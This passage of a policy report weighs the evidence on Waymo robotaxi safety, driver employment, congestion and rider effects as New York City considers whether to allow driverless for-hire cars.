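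Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Streetsblog NYC suggested that the gap between Los Angeles and San Francisco might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The San Francisco result matters for New York because, of the four cities, San Francisco has the dense streets most like New York's.

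IIHS relied on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that the company publishes voluntarily, and did not collect its own data on Waymo's driving. Other AV companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for them. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### The Hunter College and Open Plans report

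Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people looking at their phones. In New York, robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers. In July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans released a report that compared Waymo with those drivers instead.

The report found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles, but that its rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times as high. In the San Francisco Bay Area, that rate was more than three times as high. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* also claimed that for-hire vehicles were 14 times safer than the average New York driver. Schwartz said that the city's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers "may in fact be safer per mile" than Waymo.

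The finding on serious crashes was based on few crashes. Waymo had three in about 220 million miles nationally, or 0.014 per million miles. The city's for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles in 2025, or 0.009 per million miles. The report's 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 0.003 to 0.040 for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the city's fleet. As an opinion article in City Journal pointed out, the report acknowledged that the data couldn't rule out similar rates.

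A more basic problem was that the numbers measured different things. The report's 16 for-hire crashes came from TLC data, where the relevant category was "critical injury", meaning one that immediately threatens life or is likely to cause long-term disability. The report's figure for all New York drivers used a much broader definition of serious injury, which included concussions and fractures.

City Journal showed that the for-hire figure was implausible. Across all vehicles in the city, 3,188 crashes caused death or serious injury and 252 of them were fatal, a ratio of about 13 to 1. For the for-hire fleet, the reported counts were 16 crashes causing death or serious injury and 15 fatal ones. If those counts were right, only one crash involving a taxi or Uber seriously injured someone without killing anyone.

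If for-hire vehicles had the same ratio as other traffic, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, not 16. That is 0.11 per million miles, roughly eight times Waymo's rate. The estimate is rough, but Waymo's rate would be only a little over a third of the estimated for-hire rate even at the top of its confidence interval.

Waymo also told the researchers about flaws in the analysis, and they retracted the safety comparison. They cited discrepancies in city agencies' data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). The revised report, released a few weeks after the original, found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Schwartz said of the second look, "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound" (Nessen,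 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

| Comparison | Human drivers | Injury crashes | Serious or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | All drivers in the areas where Waymo operates | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | All drivers in four cities | 81% fewer | No separate figure |
| Hunter and Open Plans, original | New York for-hire drivers | 67% fewer | About 50% more (retracted) |
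| Hunter and Open Plans, corrected | New York for-hire drivers | 62% fewer | 87% fewer |

Even after the correction, how much safer Waymo appears depends on which drivers it is compared with. Waymo has 18% as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver where it operates, but 38% as many as New York's for-hire drivers. The second figure is more relevant to a city deciding whether to let robotaxis compete with taxis.

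Professional drivers are not necessarily safer in every respect. City Journal noted that in the original report, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly higher injury crash rates than other New York drivers, and yellow cabs had even higher rates. The corrected comparison is also between Waymo's driving in other cities and for-hire driving in New York, so it partly measures differences between the cities.

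NYC DOT's standard for test cars, "more safely than a human driver", doesn't specify which kind of human driver. Open Plans now recommends requiring robotaxi companies to compare their cars with for-hire drivers before they can get a license. On its page for the report *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans calls Waymo's early safety record "encouraging" but says the cars need to drive more miles in more conditions.

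### Failures and recalls

A low crash rate can hide dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Austin's school district reported that Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in the fall of 2025. It said some of these violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. NHTSA had opened an investigation that October after a similar case in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December.

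Waymo's crash statistics include those cases only if the car hit something. The cases are still serious, because the law on school buses is meant to protect children whom a driver may not see in time.

In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before it hit the child. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

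Waymo's estimate covers how quickly the car reacted once the child appeared. A careful driver might already have slowed down because of the school and the double-parked cars. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo had driven cautiously enough for the setting.

An earlier recall in 2025 covered more than 1,200 Waymos because of software that led to collisions with road barriers, according to the *Robotaxi Open Letter* from a drivers' union. Waymo can do this kind of recall with a software update, without taking the cars to a garage. The same faulty software can run on every car in the fleet, so one mistake can recur in several cities until Waymo fixes it. A successful update then improves all the cars at once, whereas retraining can't improve all human drivers at once.

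Waymo's cars have also had trouble with highway work zones. The company's published comparison covers only surface streets, so readers can't use it to judge how serious that problem is. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison.

By contrast, none of Waymo's three serious crashes was obviously caused by a software fault. In one, a human driver going 98 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including a Waymo, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. That crash killed a person in another car. In a second crash, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then fatally struck the motorcyclist, City Journal reported.

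The Frisc found that Waymo hadn't reported the San Francisco crash to California's DMV, or another in which a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, ran into a door that Waymo passengers had opened into a bike lane. Hanki is suing the company. The omissions show why a regulator shouldn't rely on one set of reports. The fatal crash is still in Waymo's published safety record, because Waymo bases that on its federal reports.

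### Who produced the evidence

In an April article for Streetsblog NYC, Schwartz and Kelly McGuinness, who directs the Hunter program, noted that all ten people who wrote the research behind Waymo's claim to be at least 80% safer than the average driver worked for the company. They also criticized Waymo for not sharing its findings from the New York tests.

The objection to company research is reasonable but has weakened since April. IIHS reached almost the same result as Waymo for injury crashes. The corrected Hunter report also found large reductions, even though it came from people with good reason to look for flaws in Waymo's record. Waymo also publishes the data behind its comparison, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

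Most of this work depends on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Underreporting injuries to NHTSA would be risky for Waymo, because injured people, police officers and insurers have their own records. Mileage is harder for outsiders to check, and inflating it would lower every crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but the method can't show how often the cars crash.

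An independent audit of Waymo's mileage would largely settle the matter. Schwartz and McGuinness want any new permit to require independent disclosure of data, which could include such an audit.

### Whether Waymo has driven enough

Schwartz told Streetsblog NYC in July that Waymo was like a rookie hitter claiming to be a star after one good game. He pointed out that it had driven about 200 million miles in six years, while Americans had driven almost 20 trillion.

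Waymo's crash record is good evidence only if the company has driven far enough that human drivers would have had a substantial number of crashes over the same distance. They would have had about 1,000 injury crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo had about 180. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and the total distance Americans drive doesn't affect that conclusion.

Schwartz's argument is much stronger for deaths. New York's for-hire vehicles had 15 fatal crashes in 1.75 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about two over the distance Waymo had driven, and Waymo had been involved in two. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. By the 3/*N* rule, it would need to drive about 350 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower than the for-hire fleet's.

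Schwartz and McGuinness also argue that public transit is safer than even very safe robotaxis. They estimate that AVs with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about 65 deaths per 100 billion passenger miles, compared with 30 for transit. If that is right, robotaxis would reduce deaths when they replaced car trips but increase them when they replaced subway trips, so the net effect in New York would depend on the mix of trips they replaced.

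### New York's streets

Schwartz and McGuinness argue that results from Phoenix and Atlanta are weak evidence about New York, which has assertive pedestrians, fast and slow cyclists, older residents, snow and flooding. Waymo's spokesperson, Ethan Teicher, partly agreed, telling Nessen that the company couldn't say "with certainty" what its safety benefit would be in New York.

The existing data give some reason for optimism about dense traffic, because streets that are much harder for people don't seem to be much harder for Waymo's cars. The benchmark rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix.

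A percentage reduction from San Francisco still shouldn't be applied to New York. New York's for-hire vehicles had only 2.15 injury crashes per million miles in the original Hunter report. Even if Waymo drove as safely there as in San Francisco, its advantage would be smaller, because the human drivers it replaced crash less often.

Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get little snow, so neither its own crash rate nor the human one reflects much driving in it. Waymo could avoid the risk by suspending service during storms, but the city would then need to know how reliably the company would get its cars off the streets before the snow began to settle.

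### Less careful rivals

Schwartz now thinks well of Waymo's driving. After about a dozen rides in San Francisco, he told Nessen that he had "felt completely safe" and expected the cars to eventually prove safer than professional drivers. His main concern is what happens when ten companies want to enter the New York market. He doubts they will all obey the speed limit as strictly as Waymo does.

Waymo's record can't resolve that concern, because safety depends on each company's software and how cautiously the company operates. Cruise also had driverless permits in California until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The evidence on Tesla is contradictory. Schwartz and McGuinness cited one analysis in which Tesla was ten times safer than Waymo and another report in which its robotaxis in Austin performed four times worse than human drivers.

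New York could deal with this by judging each company on its own record. A rule that allowed all "autonomous vehicles" would let weaker companies benefit from Waymo's results. If a company refused to publish its driverless mileage, the city couldn't calculate its crash rate and could reject its application for that reason.

Schwartz has also warned that terrorists could hack AVs, and he coauthored *Autokill*, a novel on the subject. Crash statistics can't measure that risk, since a fleet could have an excellent record until the day of an attack. Regulators would need separate security tests by outside experts.

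### What a useful New York test would measure

A test with safety drivers could provide much better evidence than the first one did, even if there were few crashes. Each time a driver took over, engineers could simulate what the software would have done otherwise. An independent reviewer could then check how many of those cases would have ended in a collision, and how severe each collision would have been. The results would need to be broken down by street type, weather and time of day.

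The test should also record illegal or obstructive driving that doesn't cause a crash, including passing school buses, blocking emergency vehicles and stopping in bike lanes. The company would have to publish its mileage and let an outside auditor check it. City agencies would have to classify injuries in for-hire crashes the same way as those in other crashes, or the mistake in the Hunter report could happen again.

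The only way to measure how often the cars crash without a person to intervene is to run them driverless, which New York law doesn't yet allow. The original Hunter figure for for-hire vehicles is 2.15 injury crashes per million miles. To show that its cars were safer than that, a company would need about 3 million driverless miles with no more than two injury crashes. Waymo's national fleet averages roughly 1,100 miles per car each week, so 100 cars could cover that distance in about six months, or somewhat longer in Manhattan traffic.

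Serious crashes are too rare for such a test to measure. Based on City Journal's estimate of how often for-hire vehicles have serious crashes, a company would need to drive about 27 million miles without one, which would take the same 100 cars more than four years. New York would have to rely mainly on results from other cities for those crashes. It could decide in advance how many injury crashes and dangerous takeovers would halt the test.

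## Judging the effect on drivers, traffic and riders

### How many drivers New York has

Almost 180,000 people hold TLC licenses, according to the TLC's *Results Are In* (2026). Opponents of robotaxis often treat this as the number of jobs at risk. In January, Bhairavi Desai of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance referred to 180,000 New Yorkers "who earn their living as TLC-licensed drivers", in a statement published with the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Midori Valdivia as Chair of Taxi and Limousine Commission* (2026).

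Many license holders drive little or not at all. More than 80,000 people work for the app platforms in any given month, according to an essay in the policy journal Vital City. Yellow cab and livery drivers add to that, but the TLC's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* lists only 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles in the city. The number of active drivers is probably closer to 100,000 than to 180,000.

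Most for-hire drivers depend on the work. In a 2024 TLC survey that Vital City cites, 81% of them worked at least 32 hours a week and 80% had no other income. The median Uber or Lyft driver grossed roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week in the year to January 2026. Over 52 weeks of work, that is about $57,000 to $73,000 before paying for the car, fuel and insurance.

The TLC protects these earnings partly by limiting the number of cars. Since 2018 it has had the power to cap for-hire vehicle licenses, and it now gives new ones almost only to wheelchair-accessible cars. The fleet is 14% smaller than in August 2019. The cap would also keep Waymo's current cars from getting new for-hire licenses, even if the TLC dropped its rule against AVs. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Fortune (2026) that its fleets are fully electric, and the TLC says no accessible electric car is on the US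 market.

The TLC has also set minimum pay per minute and per mile for Uber and Lyft drivers since 2019. The companies got around it by locking drivers out of their apps, and some drivers said this cost them nearly half their income. The TLC added protections against lockouts in June 2025.

Minimum rates protect what a driver earns from each trip, but they don't guarantee enough trips. If robotaxis took some of the rides, New York's drivers would probably lose income mainly by waiting longer between passengers. The rates also set a minimum cost for a human-driven ride, which gives companies an extra reason to want driverless cars.

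### How many jobs a fleet could replace

The Taxi Workers Alliance opposes even small pilots because it expects them to grow. Some drivers also fear harm from the first cars. Michele Dottin, a Brooklyn resident who has driven for 11 years, told News 12 that drivers would suffer from "even one autonomous vehicle".

The size of the fleet matters because, by a rough calculation, one busy robotaxi could give as many rides as nearly three drivers. In September 2026, Waymo's California cars each gave about 170 rides a week, based on the state's ride total and Bloomberg's fleet estimates. Uber and Lyft gave about 5 million rides a week in New York in December 2025, or roughly 60 for each of their 80,000 active drivers.

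A fleet of 2,000 robotaxis, the size used in the Hunter College and Open Plans traffic estimates, would give about 340,000 rides a week. If all of those riders would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft, the two companies' drivers would lose about 7% of their trips, or the work of about 5,500 people. At the same rate, eight cars would replace the work of about 22 people.

The loss would be smaller if robotaxis attracted new riders, or if slow Manhattan traffic limited each car to fewer trips. Uber and Lyft trips also grew by 4.9% in 2025, so a fleet of 2,000 would take over trips equal to less than a year and a half of that growth. At first, many drivers would most likely earn somewhat less, rather than thousands losing their jobs at once.

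Robotaxis also create some work. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Leah Kaplan, a George Washington University researcher, says that removing the driver splits the job into new roles, such as remote operations, customer support and maintenance. Waymo has partnered with Bronx Community College on an automotive technology program. Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymos.

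There are probably far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs. The new Nashville depot has just over 70 full-time workers for a fleet that should reach the hundreds, which would mean less than one worker for every two cars. That count leaves out remote and support staff, but many of them may work in other cities.

### What has happened to drivers' pay elsewhere

Most of the evidence comes from Gridwise, a company that tracks rideshare drivers' earnings. It has compared cities that have robotaxis with the country as a whole.

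| Period compared | Measure | Cities with robotaxis | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | +1.0% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Trips per hour | −5.3% across five cities; nearly −10% in Los Angeles | −2.6% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Hourly gross pay | Los Angeles −3.7%, San Francisco −1.7%, Phoenix −0.4% | +1.8% |
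| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Platform's share of the fare | −17.6% across five cities | +6.9% |

The July figures come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Gridwise (2026) published the late-2025 results in January, and The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives the hourly pay for each city.

In the newest results, from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, San Francisco drivers' quarterly pay rose 16% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The median fare there stayed at $16.95, while the amount that Uber or Lyft kept from a typical trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64. The two companies seem to have given up some revenue to keep drivers, and perhaps riders, from leaving.

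Los Angeles drivers have fared worse. The platforms' share of the fare fell by only 3.3% there, and drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

Quarterly pay is also a poor measure of hourly pay, because it rises if drivers work more hours, or if part-timers quit and leave more rides for everyone else. Gridwise cautions that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market.

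A drivers' union in Atlanta says its members have had lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025, but Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says Uber drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". The union told Axios (*Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026) that it has no aggregated data and that rising gas and insurance costs could be part of the problem. Khosrowshahi has said Uber is recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, which could explain higher earnings for those who remain.

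The evidence so far suggests that robotaxis leave fewer rides for each driver. Whether drivers' incomes also fall depends partly on what Uber and Lyft do.

### Would blocking robotaxis cost lives and raise fares?

Supporters of robotaxis reply that protecting drivers' jobs harms other people. City Journal called concern about jobs the main reason the cars remain illegal in New York. If the cars are safer and cheaper than human drivers, keeping them illegal makes riders pay more and puts both riders and pedestrians at greater risk.

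The safety benefit of a modest fleet would be small. New York's for-hire vehicles were involved in 15 fatal crashes in 2025. If 2,000 robotaxis took 7% of those vehicles' trips and never had a fatal crash, they would prevent about one fatal crash a year. They would also prevent perhaps ten or so crashes that cause serious injuries. Robotaxis would have to take most of the drivers' work to prevent many more deaths by replacing taxis and Ubers.

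Robotaxis could save more lives without putting drivers out of work if they replaced trips in private cars. Anthony Perez, Waymo's policy manager for the Northeast, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that the company wants to get people out of their own cars. Streetsblog pointed out that Waymo offered no proof that this was happening.

The evidence on fares is also thin. S&P Global projects that robotaxi companies will probably need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale. Human-driven rides cost about $3.25 a mile, according to Gridwise, and Quartz described the difference as a saving of more than 60%. That saving is only projected, and Waymo has tended to charge more than Uber and Lyft, although The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft* reports that the gap is shrinking. In San Francisco, the median Uber and Lyft fare fell only relative to inflation during two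 years of competition with Waymo. New Yorkers may eventually get much cheaper rides, but blocking robotaxis hasn't yet cost them much in fares.

### How Uber's arrival shapes the debate

New York's taxi drivers have faced new competition before. Because the city limited the number of taxi medallions, their price rose above $1 million. In the early 2010s, Uber avoided that limit by registering its cars under the city's black car licenses, which had no cap.

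By 2015, the City Council was considering a limit on Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio Mode," named after the mayor at the time, to its app. It warned customers they would wait 25 minutes for a car if the limit passed. The Council never passed it, and the number of Ubers grew to more than 80,000, Khalifeh reported. The city didn't stop issuing most new licenses until 2018.

Medallion prices collapsed. A medallion now sells for around $100,000, according to Nessen and Khalifeh (2026) in *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare*. Many drivers had taken out predatory loans to buy their medallions, and several killed themselves before the city agreed to restructure the debts in 2021, after the hunger strike that Mamdani joined.

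Uber's arrival may not have reduced New York taxi drivers' annual earnings. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024) summarizes a study that compared cities Uber entered at different times. Four years after Uber arrived in cities with unregulated taxi markets, higher-earning taxi drivers made $1,200 a year less and lower-earning drivers made $600 less. In New York, both groups seem to have earned slightly more than before.

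The study covers 2010 to 2016, so it misses the last years of Uber's growth, and its earnings figures don't include the value of a medallion. Still, it suggests that the worst damage in New York came more from debt and the collapse in medallion prices than from lower fares. Most of today's app drivers don't own a medallion, although many have car loans.

Robotaxis could hurt drivers in a way that Uber didn't, because taxi drivers who lose passengers to Waymo can't switch to driving for it, as they could with Uber. But the city is much better prepared than it was for Uber. The TLC now caps licenses, sets minimum pay and bars AVs from for-hire work, so Waymo can't enter under a different license, as Uber did. Uber's other tactic, making the service popular before officials can restrict it, could still work if Waymo gets permission to start small.

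### Compensating drivers or limiting the fleet

In late 2025, Waymo offered Governor Hochul a $20 million fund for displaced workers if the state legalized robotaxis, according to a New York Times report cited in a Vital City essay. By the essay's calculation, splitting the fund among 180,000 licensed drivers would give each a one-time payment of $111, about half a day's gross earnings.

The $111 figure may understate the offer, because a fund for displaced workers wouldn't pay everyone with a license. The fund would pay $250 each if shared among 80,000 active app drivers, or about $3,600 each, roughly three weeks' gross earnings, if shared among the 5,500 whose work a fleet of 2,000 cars could replace. A larger problem is that the sum was fixed, while the harm to drivers would increase with the number of cars.

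Vital City proposes requiring robotaxi companies to lease or buy a medallion from an existing owner for each car. City Council member Gale Brewer's bill, Int. 94, is similar. At today's price, 2,000 medallions would cost about $200 million, ten times Waymo's offer, and the added demand would probably push the price up.

Much of that money might not reach drivers. The hedge fund MarbleGate owns more than 2,000 medallions, enough to supply the whole fleet. The Vital City essay therefore proposes that owners who still drive their own cabs go first. Most app drivers own no medallion, so the essay suggests helping them through a surcharge on every robotaxi ride and priority for depot, cleaning and remote-assistance jobs.

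| Remedy | Who has proposed it | Value for a fleet of 2,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time fund | Waymo | $20 million in total | Doesn't grow with the fleet |
| A medallion for each car | Vital City; Int. 94 is similar | About $200 million at today's price | Pays medallion owners, who are often not drivers |
| Fee of 50 cents to $1 per ride | Atlanta drivers' union | About $9 million to $18 million a year | Riders may end up paying it |
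| Cap on the number of robotaxis | Atlanta drivers' union | No payment, but protects some work | Limits the benefits to riders too |
| Paid human monitor in each car | Minneapolis ordinance | At least one job per car at any time | Removes most of the savings from driverless cars |

Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, described the Minneapolis proposal, under which monitors would earn at least the minimum wage.

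A ride fee seems to suit app drivers best, because it raises money in proportion to the rides they lose. A fee of $1 a ride would raise nearly as much each year as Waymo's one-time offer. Adding a medallion requirement could compensate taxi owners and limit the size of the fleet.

The city may not be able to wait indefinitely for better terms. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let companies deploy AVs over state and local objections. Vital City reports that the bill has been stalled since February but could pass as part of a larger transportation bill. It isn't clear whether the act would override the TLC's licensing powers.

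### Empty miles and parking

The traffic argument is mainly about deadheading, or driving without a passenger. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analyzed 86 million miles that Waymo reported to California's regulator between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars had a passenger for only about 54% of those miles. The share rose at first, then leveled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025.

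The Hunter College and Open Plans report compared Waymo's cars in California with Uber and Lyft cars in New York. For every mile with a passenger, a Waymo drives another 0.71 miles empty, and an Uber or Lyft drives 0.49. A Waymo therefore drives 14.8% more in total to carry passengers the same distance. Some accounts, including Vital City's, apply the 14.8% to empty miles alone, which understates the difference in empty miles of about 45%.

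The effect on traffic depends on whose trips the robotaxis replace. Streetsblog NYC reported that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles a day if they replaced no existing taxi trips. If every robotaxi trip replaced an Uber or Lyft trip, the increase would be about 38,000 miles, based on the report's ratios. New York's for-hire vehicles drive about 4.8 million miles a day, so these increases would be about 6% and 0.8%.

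Parking matters more than the difference in deadheading. In California, Waymos spend about 58% of their waiting time parked, which would be hard to do in much of New York. The researchers estimate that each percentage-point drop in that share adds 1.5% to a robotaxi's empty miles. If the cars could park for only 25% of their waiting time, the fleet would drive another 62,000 miles a day. Together with the 38,000 miles above, that would add about 2% to for-hire driving.

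An increase of that size seems unlikely to cause the "unprecedented gridlock multiplier" that Open Plans warned of. The warning would be more plausible for a larger fleet, or for one that spent most of its time in Manhattan, where traffic has only recently improved. Congestion pricing cut the number of vehicles entering the toll zone by 11% in 2025 and raised speeds inside it by 4.6%, according to figures the TLC cites.

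Waymo told Streetsblog NYC that its deadheading is decreasing. Abdelhalim's figures partly support this. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8, but the share of miles without a passenger stopped improving. Waymo also said its cars would be only a fraction of New York's fleet and agreed that parking would be a challenge.

Giving robotaxis reserved curb space would reduce their empty driving but take that space from others. When the TLC asked drivers what most affects their workday, 29.4% said curb space for pickups and drop-offs, the most common answer. The city could easily end up giving Waymo curb space that the drivers it licenses have been asking for.

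A charge on empty driving would target the problem more precisely than a fee on rides. A report commissioned by the New York City Council some years ago proposed charging Uber and Lyft for the time their cars spend without passengers in Manhattan south of 96th Street. Abdelhalim argues in *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* that robotaxi fleets are ideal for a mileage fee because their owners already track every mile. Open Plans also suggests more pickup and drop-off zones, and possibly limits on robotaxis in dense areas with good transit.

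### Effects on transit

Robotaxis would add the most traffic if they drew people from the subway, buses and bikes. Tunca, a University of Maryland researcher, has modeled how a company like Waymo might enter a market with low prices that Uber and Lyft then have to match. In the model, cheaper rides attract people from other kinds of transportation, and in many cases congestion rises and customers wait longer (Maryland Smith, 2026). The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect in New York.

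Zipper and Open Plans are both skeptics in this debate. Open Plans would rather see the city use automation to fill gaps in public transit. Their case is strongest in Manhattan, where most robotaxi trips would have a good transit alternative.

It is weaker in the other boroughs. Vital City cites a 2016 estimate that 43% of residents outside Manhattan live beyond a reasonable walk from the subway, and 60% of Bronx households have no car. The essay proposes requiring companies to serve such areas first, in exchange for later access to Manhattan, and to discount trips that end at a subway or bus stop.

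But those areas don't seem to lack cars for hire. Uber and Lyft trips grew by at least 7.5% in every borough except Manhattan in the year to January 2026, and average waits were under seven minutes everywhere. Many residents just can't afford to ride every day. Robotaxis would help them mainly if they brought lower fares, so a city that wanted this benefit would need a license that covered fares as well as service areas.

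### What riders would gain

The clearest benefit is for blind passengers who travel with service dogs. Human drivers sometimes illegally turn them away, and a Waymo has no driver to do so. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York told Jefferson that robotaxis "will obey the laws, the human element, not so much".

Robotaxis could leave wheelchair users worse off. New York added more than a thousand accessible for-hire vehicles in the past year, while an operator of all-electric robotaxis currently has no accessible model to buy. Drivers also help some passengers with doors, bags and finding the right entrance. A city could require accessible cars from the start, as the TLC does for most new licenses.

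Riding without a driver removes the risk that the driver will harass or assault the passenger, which matters especially to women traveling alone at night. It doesn't protect passengers from people outside the car, and a robotaxi that stops for anyone in its path may not be able to drive away from them. Riders also give up some privacy. In July, police in San Mateo, California, detained two teenagers after a Waymo's sensors flagged a safety concern, Jefferson reported.

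Robotaxis could improve service late at night, when fewer people want to drive. But Waymo's New York tests took place during the day, according to Vital City, so they don't show how the cars would handle the city after dark. Riders also might not get a car sooner. In one comparison reported by The Rideshare Guy, customers waited an average of 5.7 minutes for a Waymo and 3.2 minutes for an Uber.

### Who pays the advocates

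Many groups in this debate have a financial interest in it. Waymo funds A Better Road Forward, and Uber supports the Independent Drivers Guild, which wants a ban. Streetsblog Empire State reported that Brendan Sexton, the Guild's president, called driverless cars a threat to New Yorkers' "safety, livelihoods, and the local economy".

The Guild says it represents more than 80,000 app drivers, and many of them no doubt share that view. But in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, Sellers (2026) thought Uber's real concern was Waymo, not workers.

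The Taxi Workers Alliance spent years criticizing Uber. In October 2026, it joined Uber and MarbleGate in a letter asking the state to put a 50-cent taxi surcharge, worth about $24 million a year, into a health fund for drivers. Four yellow cab drivers had died on the job over the summer. The three also share an interest in limiting competition from robotaxis, though the letter wasn't about that. MarbleGate could also profit if the city made Waymo lease medallions.

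Open Plans, which published the traffic findings, and Streetsblog, which covered them, have the same parent company, as Streetsblog disclosed in its article. They are therefore not independent sources. However, the mileage data came from Waymo's own reports to California, and Abdelhalim reached a similar result at MIT.
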